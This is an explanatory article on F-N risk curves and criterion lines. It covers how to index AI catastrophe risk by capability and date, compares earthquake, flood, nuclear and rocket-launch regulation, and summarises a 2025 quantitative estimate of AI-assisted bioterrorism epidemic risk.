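# Risk curves for AI indexed by capability and by date

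## F-N curves, criterion lines and the assumption of a constant rate

A risk curve shows how often events of at least a given size are likely to happen. Safety engineers draw such curves for chemical plants, dams and railways, usually measuring size in deaths. Regulators in several countries compare the curves with a line that marks the most risk they will tolerate. Researchers have begun to propose something similar for artificial intelligence (AI). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommended that companies define limits on the likelihood and severity of harm from their most advanced systems, and that regulators explore doing the same. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) described one possible regime, in which regulators set thresholds in advance and compare them with the results of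 developers' risk modeling.

An engineer can describe a chemical plant's risk with a single curve by assuming that the plant will run next year much as it runs now. AI developers replace their leading models every few months, so a curve that describes this year's systems may be wrong for next year's. Analysts can adapt the industrial curve by drawing a separate one for each level of AI capability or for each date.

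### How the curve is built

An F-N curve plots F, the expected number of events per year that kill at least N people, against N. An accident that kills 100 people also counts towards F at N = 10 and N = 50, so the curve never rises as N grows. F is the rate at which events of any size occur, multiplied by the probability that an event kills at least N people.

F(N) = (events per year) × P(deaths ≥ N, given an event)

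Both axes are normally logarithmic because the range of interest may run from one death to many thousands and from one event a year to one in a billion years. Logarithmic axes also make slopes easy to read. If the probability of at least N deaths is proportional to 1/N, the curve is a straight line with a slope of -1. If it is proportional to 1/N², the slope is -2.

TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, gives the example of a system that can have two kinds of accident. One kills 10 people and has a probability of 1 in 100 per year, and the other kills 100 and has a probability of 1 in 1,000 per year. Together they occur at a rate of 0.011 per year, and one accident in eleven is the large one. F, the yearly rate of accidents that kill at least N people, is 0.011 for N up to 10, 0.001 for N from 11 to 100, and zero beyond that. Adding up F over every positive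 whole number N gives the expected deaths per year, here 0.2.

(The textbook's figures are yearly probabilities, whereas F is a frequency. For rare events the two are almost equal. They part company when events become common, because a frequency can exceed one per year and a probability cannot.)

### The British point and the Dutch line

To decide whether a risk is too high, regulators compare its F-N curve with a criterion line. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the criterion in the general form F(N) ≤ C/N^α, where C sets the height of the line and α its steepness.

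Britain's official criterion is a single point. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the Health and Safety Executive's 2001 account of how it makes decisions, proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 per year. The limit applies to one "major industrial activity", for example all the chemical units that one company controls at one location, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. It is based on studies of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, which Parliament discussed. After improvements to the installations, ministers judged their risk to be just tolerable.

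HSE calls its criteria guidelines to be used with common sense. It says that they apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The figure is still current, since HSE's web page *Reducing risks, protecting people*, last updated in July 2024, presents the document as the approach HSE inspectors use.

A point becomes a line only when somebody chooses a slope. HSE did so in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a note for inspectors of major hazard sites which it has since withdrawn. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", and COMAH is the British regime for controlling major accident hazards.) The note assumes that the point lies on a line with a slope of -1. On such a line F × N is the same everywhere, and at the British point it equals 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01. So the line is

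F(N) = 0.01/N

and it allows accidents with 10 or more deaths once in 1,000 years, and accidents with 1,000 or more once in 100,000 years. The 50-death point is policy; everything else on the line is extrapolation. The same note also recorded that HSE did not, at the time, enforce risk reduction on grounds of societal risk alone, meaning the risk of many deaths at once as distinct from the risk to any one person.

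The Dutch line is steeper. The *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (Staatsblad, 2004), a decree on the safety of people who live or work near hazardous sites, set reference values of 1 in 100,000 per year for 10 or more deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 or more, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 or more. These values lie on the line F(N) = 0.001/N², so the frequency falls a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths.

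| Deaths (at least) | British line, per year | Dutch line, per year | British allowance as a multiple of the Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 500 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 10,000 |

The curve for the textbook system with two accidents lies above both criterion lines. At 100 deaths, its frequency is 10 times that of the British line and 10,000 times that of the Dutch line.

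The two slopes reflect a disagreement about how to weigh large accidents. TU Delft calls a slope of -1 risk neutral, because it gives equal weight to frequency and to the number of deaths, and calls the Dutch slope risk averse. The usual defence of aversion is that the public minds 1,000 deaths in one explosion more than 1,000 deaths in separate road accidents. HSE's withdrawn guidance, by contrast, reports that research had questioned building such aversion into the mathematics, and tells inspectors to use expected loss of life instead. The choice of slope matters a good deal for AI because much of the concern is about events far larger than any chemical plant could cause, and the gap between the lines is widest at that scale.

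TU Delft also reconstructs the height of the Dutch line from a national limit. It starts with a ceiling on deaths for the whole country and divides it among the sites where the activity takes place. With about 1,000 sites, and particular values for risk aversion and for how voluntary the risk is, C comes out at 0.001. The limit for one site therefore depends on how many sites there are, and with ten times as many, C would be ten times smaller.

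The Dutch line is also a guide rather than a hard limit. Under the 2004 decree, an authority had to compare a site's curve with the reference values and explain its decision. TU Delft notes that the authority had to justify the risk even when the curve stayed below the line. Dutch law has since loosened the requirement further. NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), a factsheet for the fire service, says the new environment act no longer prescribes a calculated F-N curve, though authorities must still take account of the yearly chance that 10 or more people die. The replacement decree, the Dutch government's *Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (2024), took effect on 1 January 2024. The old line, which Dutch planners call the "orientation value", is still used in practice. A month after the decree took effect, Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Handreiking externe veiligheid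 artikel 7.18* (2024) still defined a raised group risk as one above that value.

### Why a constant rate suits a chemical plant

The plain F-N curve has no time axis. It describes a stationary hazard, whose rate and spread of severities stay the same from year to year. This is a fair approximation for a chemical plant of fixed design, because the chemicals and equipment stay the same and roughly the same number of people live nearby. Past failures of similar equipment are good evidence about future ones, so an analyst can estimate the failure rate by dividing the number of failures by the years of operation.

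Engineers do not take the assumption of a constant rate literally. A handbook on probabilities in the Dutch series Publicatiereeks Gevaarlijke Stoffen (1997) includes a section on the bath-tub curve, the standard picture of equipment that fails often when new, then at a low and steady rate, then more often again as it wears out. The constant rate describes the middle period. Regulators also allow for change, mostly by asking for periodic reviews. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance for inspectors of hazardous installations, describes a continuing duty on operators to review their risks as circumstances, technology and knowledge change. The Staatsblad decree barred an authority from relying on an operator's risk figures if the operator had last updated them more than five years before the decision.

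If the rate of some kind of AI-related disaster doubles every year, an analyst who estimates it by averaging over the past ten years will get about a tenth of the true average for the coming year. If the estimate is updated every five years, the rate will grow 32-fold between updates. Touzet and colleagues conclude that risk modelling for AI has to be iterative, with new estimates as test results and incident reports come in, partly because data are sparse and change is rapid.

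The severity of events can change too, and the effect of that change depends on the criterion line. If a new technology doubles the number of attacks without changing their death tolls, the whole curve moves up by a factor of two. If it doubles the death toll of every attack, the curve moves to the right. The highest frequency of attacks that stays under the British line is then half what it was before, and the highest that stays under the Dutch line is a quarter.

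### From a rate to a probability over several years

When the rate changes over time, a single "per year" figure no longer fully describes the risk, and two other quantities become useful. The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance per unit of time that an event happens at time t, given that it has not happened yet. The cumulative probability is the chance of at least one event over a whole period.

To get from one to the other, consider the chance that nothing has happened so far. In each short stretch of time dt, a fraction h(t)dt of that chance disappears. If H stands for the hazard rate added up over the whole period, the chance of no event at all is exp(-H), so

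P(at least one event) = 1 - exp(-H)

With a constant rate, H is the rate multiplied by the number of years. A site that sat on the British point for ten years would have H = 10 × 0.0002 = 0.002, and about a 0.2% chance of an accident with 50 or more deaths. The probability is nearly equal to H when H is small, as it is here, and approaches 100% as H grows.

The exceedance frequency F(N) can serve as the hazard rate for events of size N or more only if earlier events do not alter the chance of later ones. Real disasters often alter that chance. After a bad accident, a government may close the plant or, for AI, restrict a class of models, and the long-run count of events will then be lower than expected from the initial rate. Such responses do not affect the chance of a first event, which is one reason to prefer that chance as a summary.

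### Curves indexed by capability and by date

An analyst who drops the assumption of a constant rate has to say what the curve depends on. A capability-conditional curve, F(N | c), gives the yearly frequency of events with at least N deaths if accessible AI has reached capability level c. Accessible AI means the most capable systems that the people who might cause the harm can use. A time-indexed curve, F(N, t), gives that frequency at date t.

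The two forms are useful for different decisions. A developer deciding what safeguards a new model needs wants F(N | c), since the developer can test the model but cannot know what year a rival will match it. Koessler and colleagues describe how a risk model can help find the capability at which risk would exceed a chosen limit, which then becomes the trigger for extra safeguards. They add that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and they recommend that companies rely mainly on the capability triggers for now. A government deciding how much to spend on vaccines or network security over the next five years needs F(N, t), which requires a forecast of AI progress.

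The forecast enters as a set of weights. Let p(c, t) be the probability that accessible AI is at level c on date t. The curve for the date is then the weighted average of the curves for the levels:

F(N, t) = sum over c of p(c, t) × F(N | c)

In an invented example with three levels of capability, events with 50 or more deaths happen at rates of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per year. For some date next year, a forecaster gives the levels probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. The average rate is 0.000145 per year, a little under the British limit of 0.0002. A year later, the forecaster's probabilities are 20%, 50% and 30%, and the average is 0.000352, well over the limit. The curve for each capability level is the same in both years, so the average rises only because the probabilities change.

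The average can also mislead. On the earlier date the average rate is below the limit, but there is a 10% chance that the world is already at the highest level, where the true rate is five times the limit. A single time-indexed curve combines uncertainty about how fast AI will improve with uncertainty about how dangerous it will be at each stage. Without the capability curves behind it, readers can't tell which uncertainty affects the result more.

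Probabilities over a period need similar care. If the path of AI progress is uncertain, the correct method is to calculate 1 - exp(-H) for each possible path and then average the results. Averaging H first gives a figure that is too high. In an extreme case where H is equally likely to be 0 or 2, it gives 63%, while the correct answer is 43%. For small values of H the difference is negligible.

### Three clocks

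"At date t" is imprecise because risk depends on a model's deployment date, its age and the calendar date. The deployment date determines what the model can do and what safeguards it has at release. As the model ages, users find ways around the safeguards and build tools that get more out of it, while the developer may fix faults. The calendar date determines everything outside the model, including the other models available, the law, the number of people with hostile intentions and the defences they face.

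The calendar date is the deployment date plus the model's age, so any two of the three clocks determine the third. Demographers have the same difficulty with year of birth, age and calendar year. However much data they have, they cannot separate steady trends in all three without an outside assumption. If incidents involving a model rise in the second year after its release, the cause might be the model's age or something else in the world that year, and one model's record is not enough to tell which.

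The choice of clock also changes what the curve covers. A curve for a deployment date describes one model, perhaps over its whole life, while a calendar curve describes all the models in use at once. Adding up the models' curves will tend to overstate the total, because an attacker who uses one model could often have done the same with another.

The formula above assumes that the curve for a given capability is the same on every date, which is unlikely. The risk at that level of capability falls when software companies patch the flaws that a model can find or health agencies stockpile treatments. It can rise when a system that only a few hundred vetted customers could use becomes cheap, or when its developer publishes the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), because many more people can then try to misuse it. Touzet and colleagues make a related point when they call capability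 scores an input to a risk model rather than its output. Scores alone leave out how attackers behave, whom they target and how the harm comes about, all of which can change while the score stays the same.

The fullest index is therefore capability and date together, F(N | c, t), with the same weights as before:

F(N, t) = sum over c of p(c, t) × F(N | c, t)

It also needs the most data, because it requires a separate curve for every cell of a grid, and even the simpler curves are based on very little data. A practical compromise is to keep the capability-conditional curve and state the date and defences for which it holds.

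### A rate that doubles every year

Suppose that AI-related events with 50 or more deaths initially occur at a rate of 1 in 100,000 per year, a twentieth of the British limit, and that the rate doubles every year. After t years the rate is 0.00001 × 2^t. It reaches the limit when 2^t = 20, which is after about 4.3 years. The limit is meant for a single industrial site, though, and may not be the right comparison for AI.

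| Years from start | Rate per year | Multiple of the British limit | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.00004 | 0.2 | 0.004% |
| 4.3 | 0.0002 | 1 | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.00064 | 3.2 | 0.09% |
| 8 | 0.00256 | 12.8 | 0.37% |
| 10 | 0.01024 | 51 | 1.5% |

Over the ten years, the hazard adds up to 0.00001 × (2^10 - 1)/ln 2, or 0.0148. The average rate is about 148 times the starting rate, and the chance of at least one such event is about 1.5%. An analyst who drew the curve in the first year and assumed a constant rate would have put the ten-year chance at 0.01%.

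Half of the ten-year hazard accumulates in the last year, and less than 2% of it before the rate crosses the limit. Because so little hazard has accumulated by then, a clean record up to the crossing point is almost no evidence about whether the rate is growing. The crossing point also depends on whether the analyst compares the limit with the current rate or with an average. The average since the start reaches the limit at about 6.5 years, more than two years after the current rate does.

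The figure of 4.3 years depends on an uncertain starting rate. Even for industrial plants, HSE warns that estimates of event frequency may be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. If the starting rate here were ten times higher, the crossing would come after one year and the ten-year probability would be about 14%. If it were ten times lower, the crossing would come after 7.6 years and the probability would be about 0.15%. Because the rate grows exponentially, a tenfold error in its starting value moves the crossing by only about 3.3 years, but it changes the ten-year probability by roughly a factor of ten.

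The date of the crossing also depends on how often developers release new models. Suppose each new generation doubles the rate. With one generation a year, the rate crosses the limit after 4.3 years, but with one every six months it does so after 2.2. The number of generations needed is the same in both cases, since the rate is still under the limit after the fourth doubling and over it after the fifth.

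## Changing hazards in earthquake, flood, nuclear and launch safety

Engineers and regulators in several older fields already work with risks that change over time. Seismologists adjust their estimate of the risk from a fault according to when it last ruptured, and flood engineers have begun to allow for climate change. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits how long a reactor can run with safety equipment out of service, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits the risk of each rocket flight. In these fields, the limits stay the same for years at a time, and most of the changes are to the risk estimates.

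### Earthquakes and the time since the last rupture

The US Geological Survey, the California Geological Survey, the Southern California Earthquake Center and partners developed UCERF3, the third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast. One version gives each fault a constant long-run rupture rate. In *Long-Term Time-Dependent Probabilities for the Third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast (UCERF3)*, Field, Biasi and colleagues present another, in which a fault's probability of rupture depends on how long ago it last ruptured. This version follows Reid's 1911 theory of elastic rebound, in which a large rupture releases the stress on a fault, so the chance of another falls, then rises as the stress builds up again.

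The calculation needs the average gap between ruptures, the time since the last one, and a measure of how irregular the gaps are. Let G(T) be the probability that a gap lasts no more than T years. If a fault has already been quiet for T years, the chance that it ruptures within the next D years is

P = [G(T + D) - G(T)] / [1 - G(T)]

If the rate is constant, T drops out of this formula, and a fault that ruptured last year is as likely to rupture as one that last ruptured three centuries ago. T strongly affects the result when the gaps between ruptures are more regular. A rupture can break several stretches of fault at once, so Field and colleagues average the gaps and the elapsed times over all the stretches it would involve.

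The table gives the chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the 30 years from 2014. According to the California Geological Survey's *UCERF3*, that magnitude matches the 1994 Northridge earthquake, and 30 years is the typical length of a mortgage.

| Fault section | Last rupture | Time since, as a multiple of the average gap | Time-dependent chance | Constant-rate chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
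| San Andreas (Coachella) | about 1680 | 1.97 | 26.8% | 14.3% |
| San Andreas (San Bernardino South) | 1812 | 1.23 | 21.9% | 12.2% |
| Owens Valley | 1872 | 0.31 | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| White Wolf | 1952 | 0.06 | 0.4% | 1.2% |

The Coachella section has gone almost twice its average interval between earthquakes without rupturing, and its time-dependent probability of rupture is nearly double the constant-rate probability. Less than a third of the average interval has passed since Owens Valley last ruptured, which cuts its probability by more than two-thirds.

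Time dependence can also change the slope of a severity curve, so an analyst can't always account for it by multiplying the whole curve by one factor. For the San Francisco region, it raises the 30-year chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more by 12%, but lowers the chance of magnitude 7.7 or more by 20%. On the northern San Andreas, Field and colleagues attribute a similar dip near magnitude 7.7 to the great earthquake of 1906.

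A large earthquake also temporarily makes others nearby more likely, and the elastic-rebound calculation leaves out these aftershocks. *A Synoptic View of the Third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast (UCERF3)* (Field, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) treats this short-term clustering on a separate time scale from the build-up of stress over decades and centuries.

The rupture dates come from historical records and from geology, including 25 prehistoric earthquakes. Most Californian faults have no known rupture date, and for these the forecasters use the absence of large ruptures since about 1875. If a fault usually ruptures at short intervals, that long a period without a rupture raises the estimate. The Maacama fault in northern California has no dated rupture, yet its estimated chance of rupturing within 30 years is 23%, about one and a half times the constant-rate figure.

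These estimates are still very uncertain. Field and colleagues combined different assumptions into 5,760 versions of the forecast, in which the figure for the Coachella section ranges from 6.7% to 60.4%. They gave the constant-rate model a weight of 20%, partly because some participants considered elastic rebound unverified. The weights reflect an informal poll at a review meeting. Revisions to the long-run rates often matter more than the time since the last rupture. Between the previous forecast and this one, the chance for the San Jacinto fault fell from 32% to 9% and the chance for the Calaveras fault rose from 8% to 25%, mostly for reasons other than the passage of time.

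Building codes have not adopted time-dependent earthquake forecasts. For California, the 2014 national hazard maps use the constant-rate version of UCERF3. Codes traditionally rely on the strength of shaking that has a set chance, such as 2%, of occurring in 50 years. A time-dependent forecast would change that strength but not the set chance.

### Floods and the years a structure will stand

The probability of an earthquake on a fault rises and falls around a long-run average, but a changing climate or a growing city can push flood risk in one direction for as long as a dike or dam stands. In *Stationarity is dead*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) argued that water engineers should stop assuming that natural systems vary within fixed bounds. They noted that the world was spending more than half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure planned on that assumption. According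 to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *21st century water management*, they also held that modelling should bring observations together but can never replace them.

Flood design usually uses the return period as its standard. A "100-year flood" is a water level with a 1% chance of being exceeded in any one year. If that chance stays constant, the probability of exceeding the level at least once in 50 years is 1 - 0.99^50, or 39%. If the yearly chance rises evenly from 1% to 2% over those 50 years, the probability is about 53%, and by the end of the period the original 100-year flood has become a 50-year flood.

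Rootzén and Katz (2013), in *Design Life Level*, proposed that engineers specify the years in which a structure will be in use and the chance of failure they will accept over the whole of that time. The design life level is the height that meets this specification. To find it, let Q_t(x) be the probability that the highest water in year t stays at or below height x. For a structure in use from 2015 to 2064 and a 5% chance of failure, the engineer looks for the x at which

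Q_2015(x) × Q_2016(x) × ... × Q_2064(x) = 0.95

(This assumes that the highest levels in different years are independent of each other.)

Rootzén and Katz illustrate the method with a hypothetical dike where both the typical yearly maximum and its spread grow by 0.2% of their starting values each year. The design life level for 2015–2064 is 11.5 metres. An engineer who assumed that the climate of 2015 would last would build to 10.9 metres, and the true chance of a flood during the dike's life would be about 6.5% instead of 5%. A dike for the following 50 years would need to be 12.6 metres high. Risk here is indexed by date, so two dikes with the same design life need different heights if they enter service in different decades.

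The average waiting time until a flood, which engineers often use to explain return periods, is a poor guide when the flood rate changes. For the 11.5-metre dike, it is 251 years if the trend continues indefinitely and 788 years if the trend stops in 2064. The difference comes entirely from years after the dike has gone out of use.

The total risk over a structure's life can be low even if its final decade is dangerous. Rootzén and Katz therefore offer a variant that limits the risk in the worst single year. A dike of 12.0 metres would keep the risk at or below 1 in 1,000 in every year from 2015 to 2064. They also recommend plotting the risk for each year, since a single yearly figure can't represent a period over which the risk changes. In their example from Fort Collins, Colorado, the chance that a winter stays above 24°F throughout is negligible in 2021 but 2.1% in 2100.

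In both variants the acceptable chance stays fixed while the height changes. Rootzén and Katz recognise that authorities could instead revise the yearly chance as conditions change, but they consider this impractical for many designs because it would be like redrawing the flood plain every year.

The estimates need long records and even then have wide margins of error. For Manjimup in Western Australia, Rootzén and Katz fitted a trend to the heaviest daily winter rainfall in each year from 1930 to 2004. Their design life level for 2011–2060 at a 5% risk is 121 millimetres, with a standard error of 36. The standard error covers only statistical uncertainty. The choice of trend adds more, because a straight line and a curve may fit the past almost equally well but diverge in the future. Rootzén and Katz advise designers to test other assumptions, to accept less risk where the model is doubtful,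 and to plan from the start for later strengthening.

Some engineers have resisted the change for this reason and argued for keeping the old method and adding a safety factor. The cause of a trend can also be hard to identify. Rootzén and Katz cite Vogel and colleagues (2011), who found that floods of a given rarity were growing two- to fivefold or more per decade in many parts of the United States, and attributed this to a mix of land use, climate and water use. Villarini and colleagues (2009) did not find strong evidence of a trend due to global climate change after removing other influences. Rootzén and Katz still prefer an explicit estimate of risk to a safety factor, because they expect climate trends to accelerate.

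### Nuclear plants and equipment out of service

A reactor's risk can change within a day because operators take pumps, valves and generators out of service to test or repair them. The NRC has separate guidelines for permanent and temporary increases in risk. Both sets of guidelines use the core damage frequency, the expected yearly rate of accidents that damage the reactor core, and the large early release frequency, the expected yearly rate of accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before emergency measures can protect people nearby.

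NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 gives guidelines for permanent changes to a plant's licensed design or operation. The guidelines are based on the size of the increase in risk and the plant's existing risk.

| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Increase in large early release frequency, per reactor-year | NRC's position |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1 million | Less than 1 in 10 million | Will consider the change without a calculation of the plant's total risk |
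| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Will consider it only if the plant's totals are below 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | More than 1 in 1 million | Will not normally consider it |

Temporary increases come under Regulatory Guide 1.177. A plant's licence sets a "completion time" for each important piece of equipment, meaning how long the plant may go on running while that equipment is unavailable. When an operator asks for a longer completion time, the quantity of interest is the extra probability of an accident during one outage:

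extra probability = (rate with the equipment out - normal rate) × time out of service

The first revision of NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011) classes an outage's effect as small if it adds less than 1 in 1 million to the probability of core damage and less than 1 in 10 million to that of a large early release. For a one-off extension, NRC would accept ten times as much if the operator took effective measures to reduce the added risk.

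Suppose that taking a backup generator out of service raises the core damage frequency by 1 in 10,000 per year. If the change were permanent, the increase would be ten times the level above which the NRC will not normally consider an application. For a temporary change, the guideline limits the increase multiplied by its duration to 1 in 1 million, so the generator could be out for a hundredth of a year, or about 88 hours. If the increase were 1 in 1,000 per year, it could be out for about nine hours.

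NRC also judges permanent changes to completion times by their effect on the yearly rate, because an allowance for each outage does not by itself limit the total risk from repeated outages. Ten outages that each used the full 1 in 1 million would add 1 in 100,000 to the year's risk, the top of the range that NRC will consider for a permanent change.

NRC can do this because it has detailed models of each plant. A probabilistic risk assessment combines the failure rates of components with the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident. Many of these component rates are constant. For example, NRC accepts a constant probability that a standby component fails when called upon. The plant's overall rate changes because its operators have changed the plant, and an analyst can recalculate it by removing the pump or generator from the model. NRC still calls its numerical boundaries indicative,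 and it requires a separate engineering review of the plant's layers of protection, partly because the models may omit unforeseen failures.

Some plants go further and calculate the permitted time from the equipment that is out of service that day. According to NRC's *Draft Revised Model Safety Evaluation for Traveler TSTF-505*, the agency made an industry template for this method available in 2012 but suspended its approval in November 2016, after staff found areas that needed further review. It approved a revised template in 2018.

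NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)* lists the latest versions as Revision 3 of Guide 1.174 (January 2018) and Revision 2 of Guide 1.177 (January 2021). NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021) announced the revision of Guide 1.177, which covers the intervals between equipment tests as well as completion times. Further changes are possible because NRC is rewriting its regulations. Its 2026 proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, includes alternative risk criteria that the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety (ACRS) selected for review.

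### Rocket launches and the single flight

The FAA limits risk per flight rather than per year. Under Part 450 of its regulations, adopted in December 2020, the expected number of casualties among the general public must not exceed 0.0001 per launch, or one casualty in 10,000 launches. A casualty is a death or serious injury, and the total covers falling debris, toxic releases and blast. No individual member of the public may face a risk above 1 in 1 million per launch. People in aircraft and workers at neighbouring launch sites have their own limits, and a vehicle's return from orbit has a separate limit.

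An analyst multiplies the probability of each kind of failure by the number of casualties it would cause on average, and adds up the results. A rocket with a 10% chance of failure meets the limit if a failure would cause no more than 0.001 casualties on average. If the chance of failure is 1%, that average can be ten times as high. An unreliable rocket can therefore fly legally over open ocean, where almost nobody is at risk.

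The estimate changes as a rocket matures, but the limit stays the same. For a vehicle with fewer than two flights, the FAA requires an estimate based on the record of earlier vehicles developed and launched in similar circumstances. After that, the estimate must account for the vehicle's own flights, including mishaps and anomalies. The FAA has changed the limit only through new rules. In 2016 it replaced separate limits of 0.00003 casualties for each of the three hazards with a single limit of 0.0001.

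Because the limit applies to each flight, it does not restrict the yearly total. Ten launches a year at the limit would give 0.001 expected casualties, and 200 would give 0.02. The British criterion instead applies to the yearly frequency at a site.

The expected number of casualties is also the same for a 1 in 10,000 chance of one casualty as for a 1 in 1 million chance of 100. The FAA addresses severe accidents with a further requirement. An operator can meet it by using a system that ends a failing flight safely, by showing that any foreseeable failure would cause no more than 0.001 casualties on average, or by demonstrating enough reliability.

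### Where the analogy with AI fails

In each of these fields, analysts have a long record of similar events or a physical model of how the rate should change, and usually both. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and no established theory links an AI model's capability to the frequency of disasters.

Without a theory of how the hazard changes, a quiet period is hard to interpret. A statistician who assumes a constant but unknown rate will lower the estimate after each year without an event, while a seismologist may raise it, as on the Maacama fault, because stress is building. A decade without an AI disaster could mean that safeguards work, or that no system has yet been capable enough to cause one.

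The possible changes in risk also differ in size. The time-dependent earthquake forecast redistributes a long-run average over time, and a reactor returns to its normal rate when the repair is finished. Flood risk is more like AI risk because it may trend in one direction for decades, but it changes slowly. If the yearly chance of a flood doubles over 50 years, an engineer who assumes a constant rate calculates a 39% chance of a flood in that period instead of 53%. In the earlier example of an AI risk that doubles every year, the same assumption gives a ten-year probability about 150 times too low. The choice between two trends that fit the past equally well matters far more when risk grows that fast.

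Launch regulation looks the most similar to AI, since the FAA has to judge new vehicles that have hardly flown. But engineers can study the failures of earlier rockets and map where debris from the next one would fall, while earlier AI models provide no such record of catastrophes. Falling debris also follows the same physical laws on every flight, whereas people who misuse a model can choose their targets and change their methods when defences improve.

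## Epidemic risk at different levels of AI capability

There are no past AI-assisted epidemics to count, so researchers can break such an event into steps and estimate each one, or ask experts and skilled forecasters for the probability of the whole event. Two studies from 2025 used these methods to estimate the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic. Each gave one estimate without new AI capabilities and others that assumed AI had certain capabilities, so each provides points on capability-conditional curves.

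*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) takes the step-by-step approach. The report, written for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, covers only individuals and groups of up to five people who build and release a virus without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. It counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Because the report leaves out state weapons programmes, larger groups and agents such as anthrax, Righetti suggests reading his estimates as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

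### Six numbers multiplied together

The model multiplies six quantities:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Number of people with the relevant education and enough money |
| L | Share of them who could produce a known virus in a working laboratory |
| O | Share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, including the police |
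| R | Share of those who would try in a given year |
| E | Chance that an attack starts an epidemic |
| D | Deaths in that epidemic |

The first five numbers give the yearly probability of an epidemic, and the sixth converts it into deaths. Righetti estimates A, L, O and R separately for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. He then adds the three groups together.

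The evidence is best for A, where there are statistics on degrees and wealth, and for D, where there are records of past pandemics. It is much weaker for R. He estimated R from the rates of other rare crimes, such as mass shootings and deliberate crashes by airline pilots, and from how many people hold beliefs that might justify an epidemic. He gave every quantity a range and ran 100,000 simulations that drew from those ranges. Without new AI capabilities, the estimated yearly probability of an epidemic was 0.15%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%.

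His main AI scenario assumes that AI has crossed two capability thresholds, one for laboratory skill and one for planning. The first is crossed when a randomised trial finds that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of STEM graduates who can produce a virus about as complex as influenza within three months. The second is crossed when graduates who use AI draw up attack plans that a panel of judges from the national security community rates as satisfactory on average.

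To represent this scenario, he raised L from 1% to 11% for STEM graduates, doubled it for biology PhDs and multiplied it by ten for everyone else. He also doubled R for the two less expert groups, since more people might try if they knew they were more likely to succeed. He left O unchanged because he assumed that AI's help with planning would roughly offset the lower average ability of the people it added. Those who can do the laboratory work without AI are unusually able, and probably good at the practical side too.

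Once AI has crossed the thresholds, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, to about 1%. Most of the newly able people belong to groups whose members are less likely to try. On the report's central values, biology PhDs account for more than two-thirds of the baseline risk, but only about a fifth of the risk afterward.

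A curve indexed by capability still contains guesses about how people will behave. If R had stayed the same in all three groups, the increase in probability would have been a little more than half as large. In Righetti's tests, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised only L, to 10% for STEM graduates, and below 33,000 when he raised only R, to one in a million. They rose above 100,000 when he raised both.

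Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, reviewed the model and gave their own estimates.

| Source of estimate | Yearly probability at baseline (90% range) | After AI crosses both thresholds (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| All 11 reviewers, medians | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
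| The six experts only, medians | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |

The two ranges overlap in every row. Righetti's range for the AI scenario starts at his central estimate for the baseline, and his baseline range extends above his central estimate for the AI scenario. Someone who learned that the true yearly risk was 0.5% could not tell from these figures whether AI had crossed the thresholds.

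The ratio between the two probabilities is less uncertain than either probability, because much of the uncertainty is about quantities that affect both columns equally. If the number of people who want to start an epidemic is a tenth of what Righetti thinks, both probabilities fall tenfold and the second is still seven times the first. The overlap therefore does not mean that AI might well make no difference. The ratio is still a matter of judgement, since the reviewers' medians imply a sixfold increase and the experts' medians alone imply a threefold one.

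The reviewers are not an independent check either, because they read a draft with Righetti's estimates and reasoning before giving their own. They still disagreed about the AI scenario. One did not expect AI to solve the technical problems for a lone attacker, and another expected a stronger effect than most people do. Some refused to raise R because they thought any figure would be too speculative.

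### From probabilities to F-N curves

Each scenario's F-N curve is its yearly probability multiplied by the chance that an epidemic kills at least N people. The curve starts at 10,000 deaths, the report's minimum for an epidemic.

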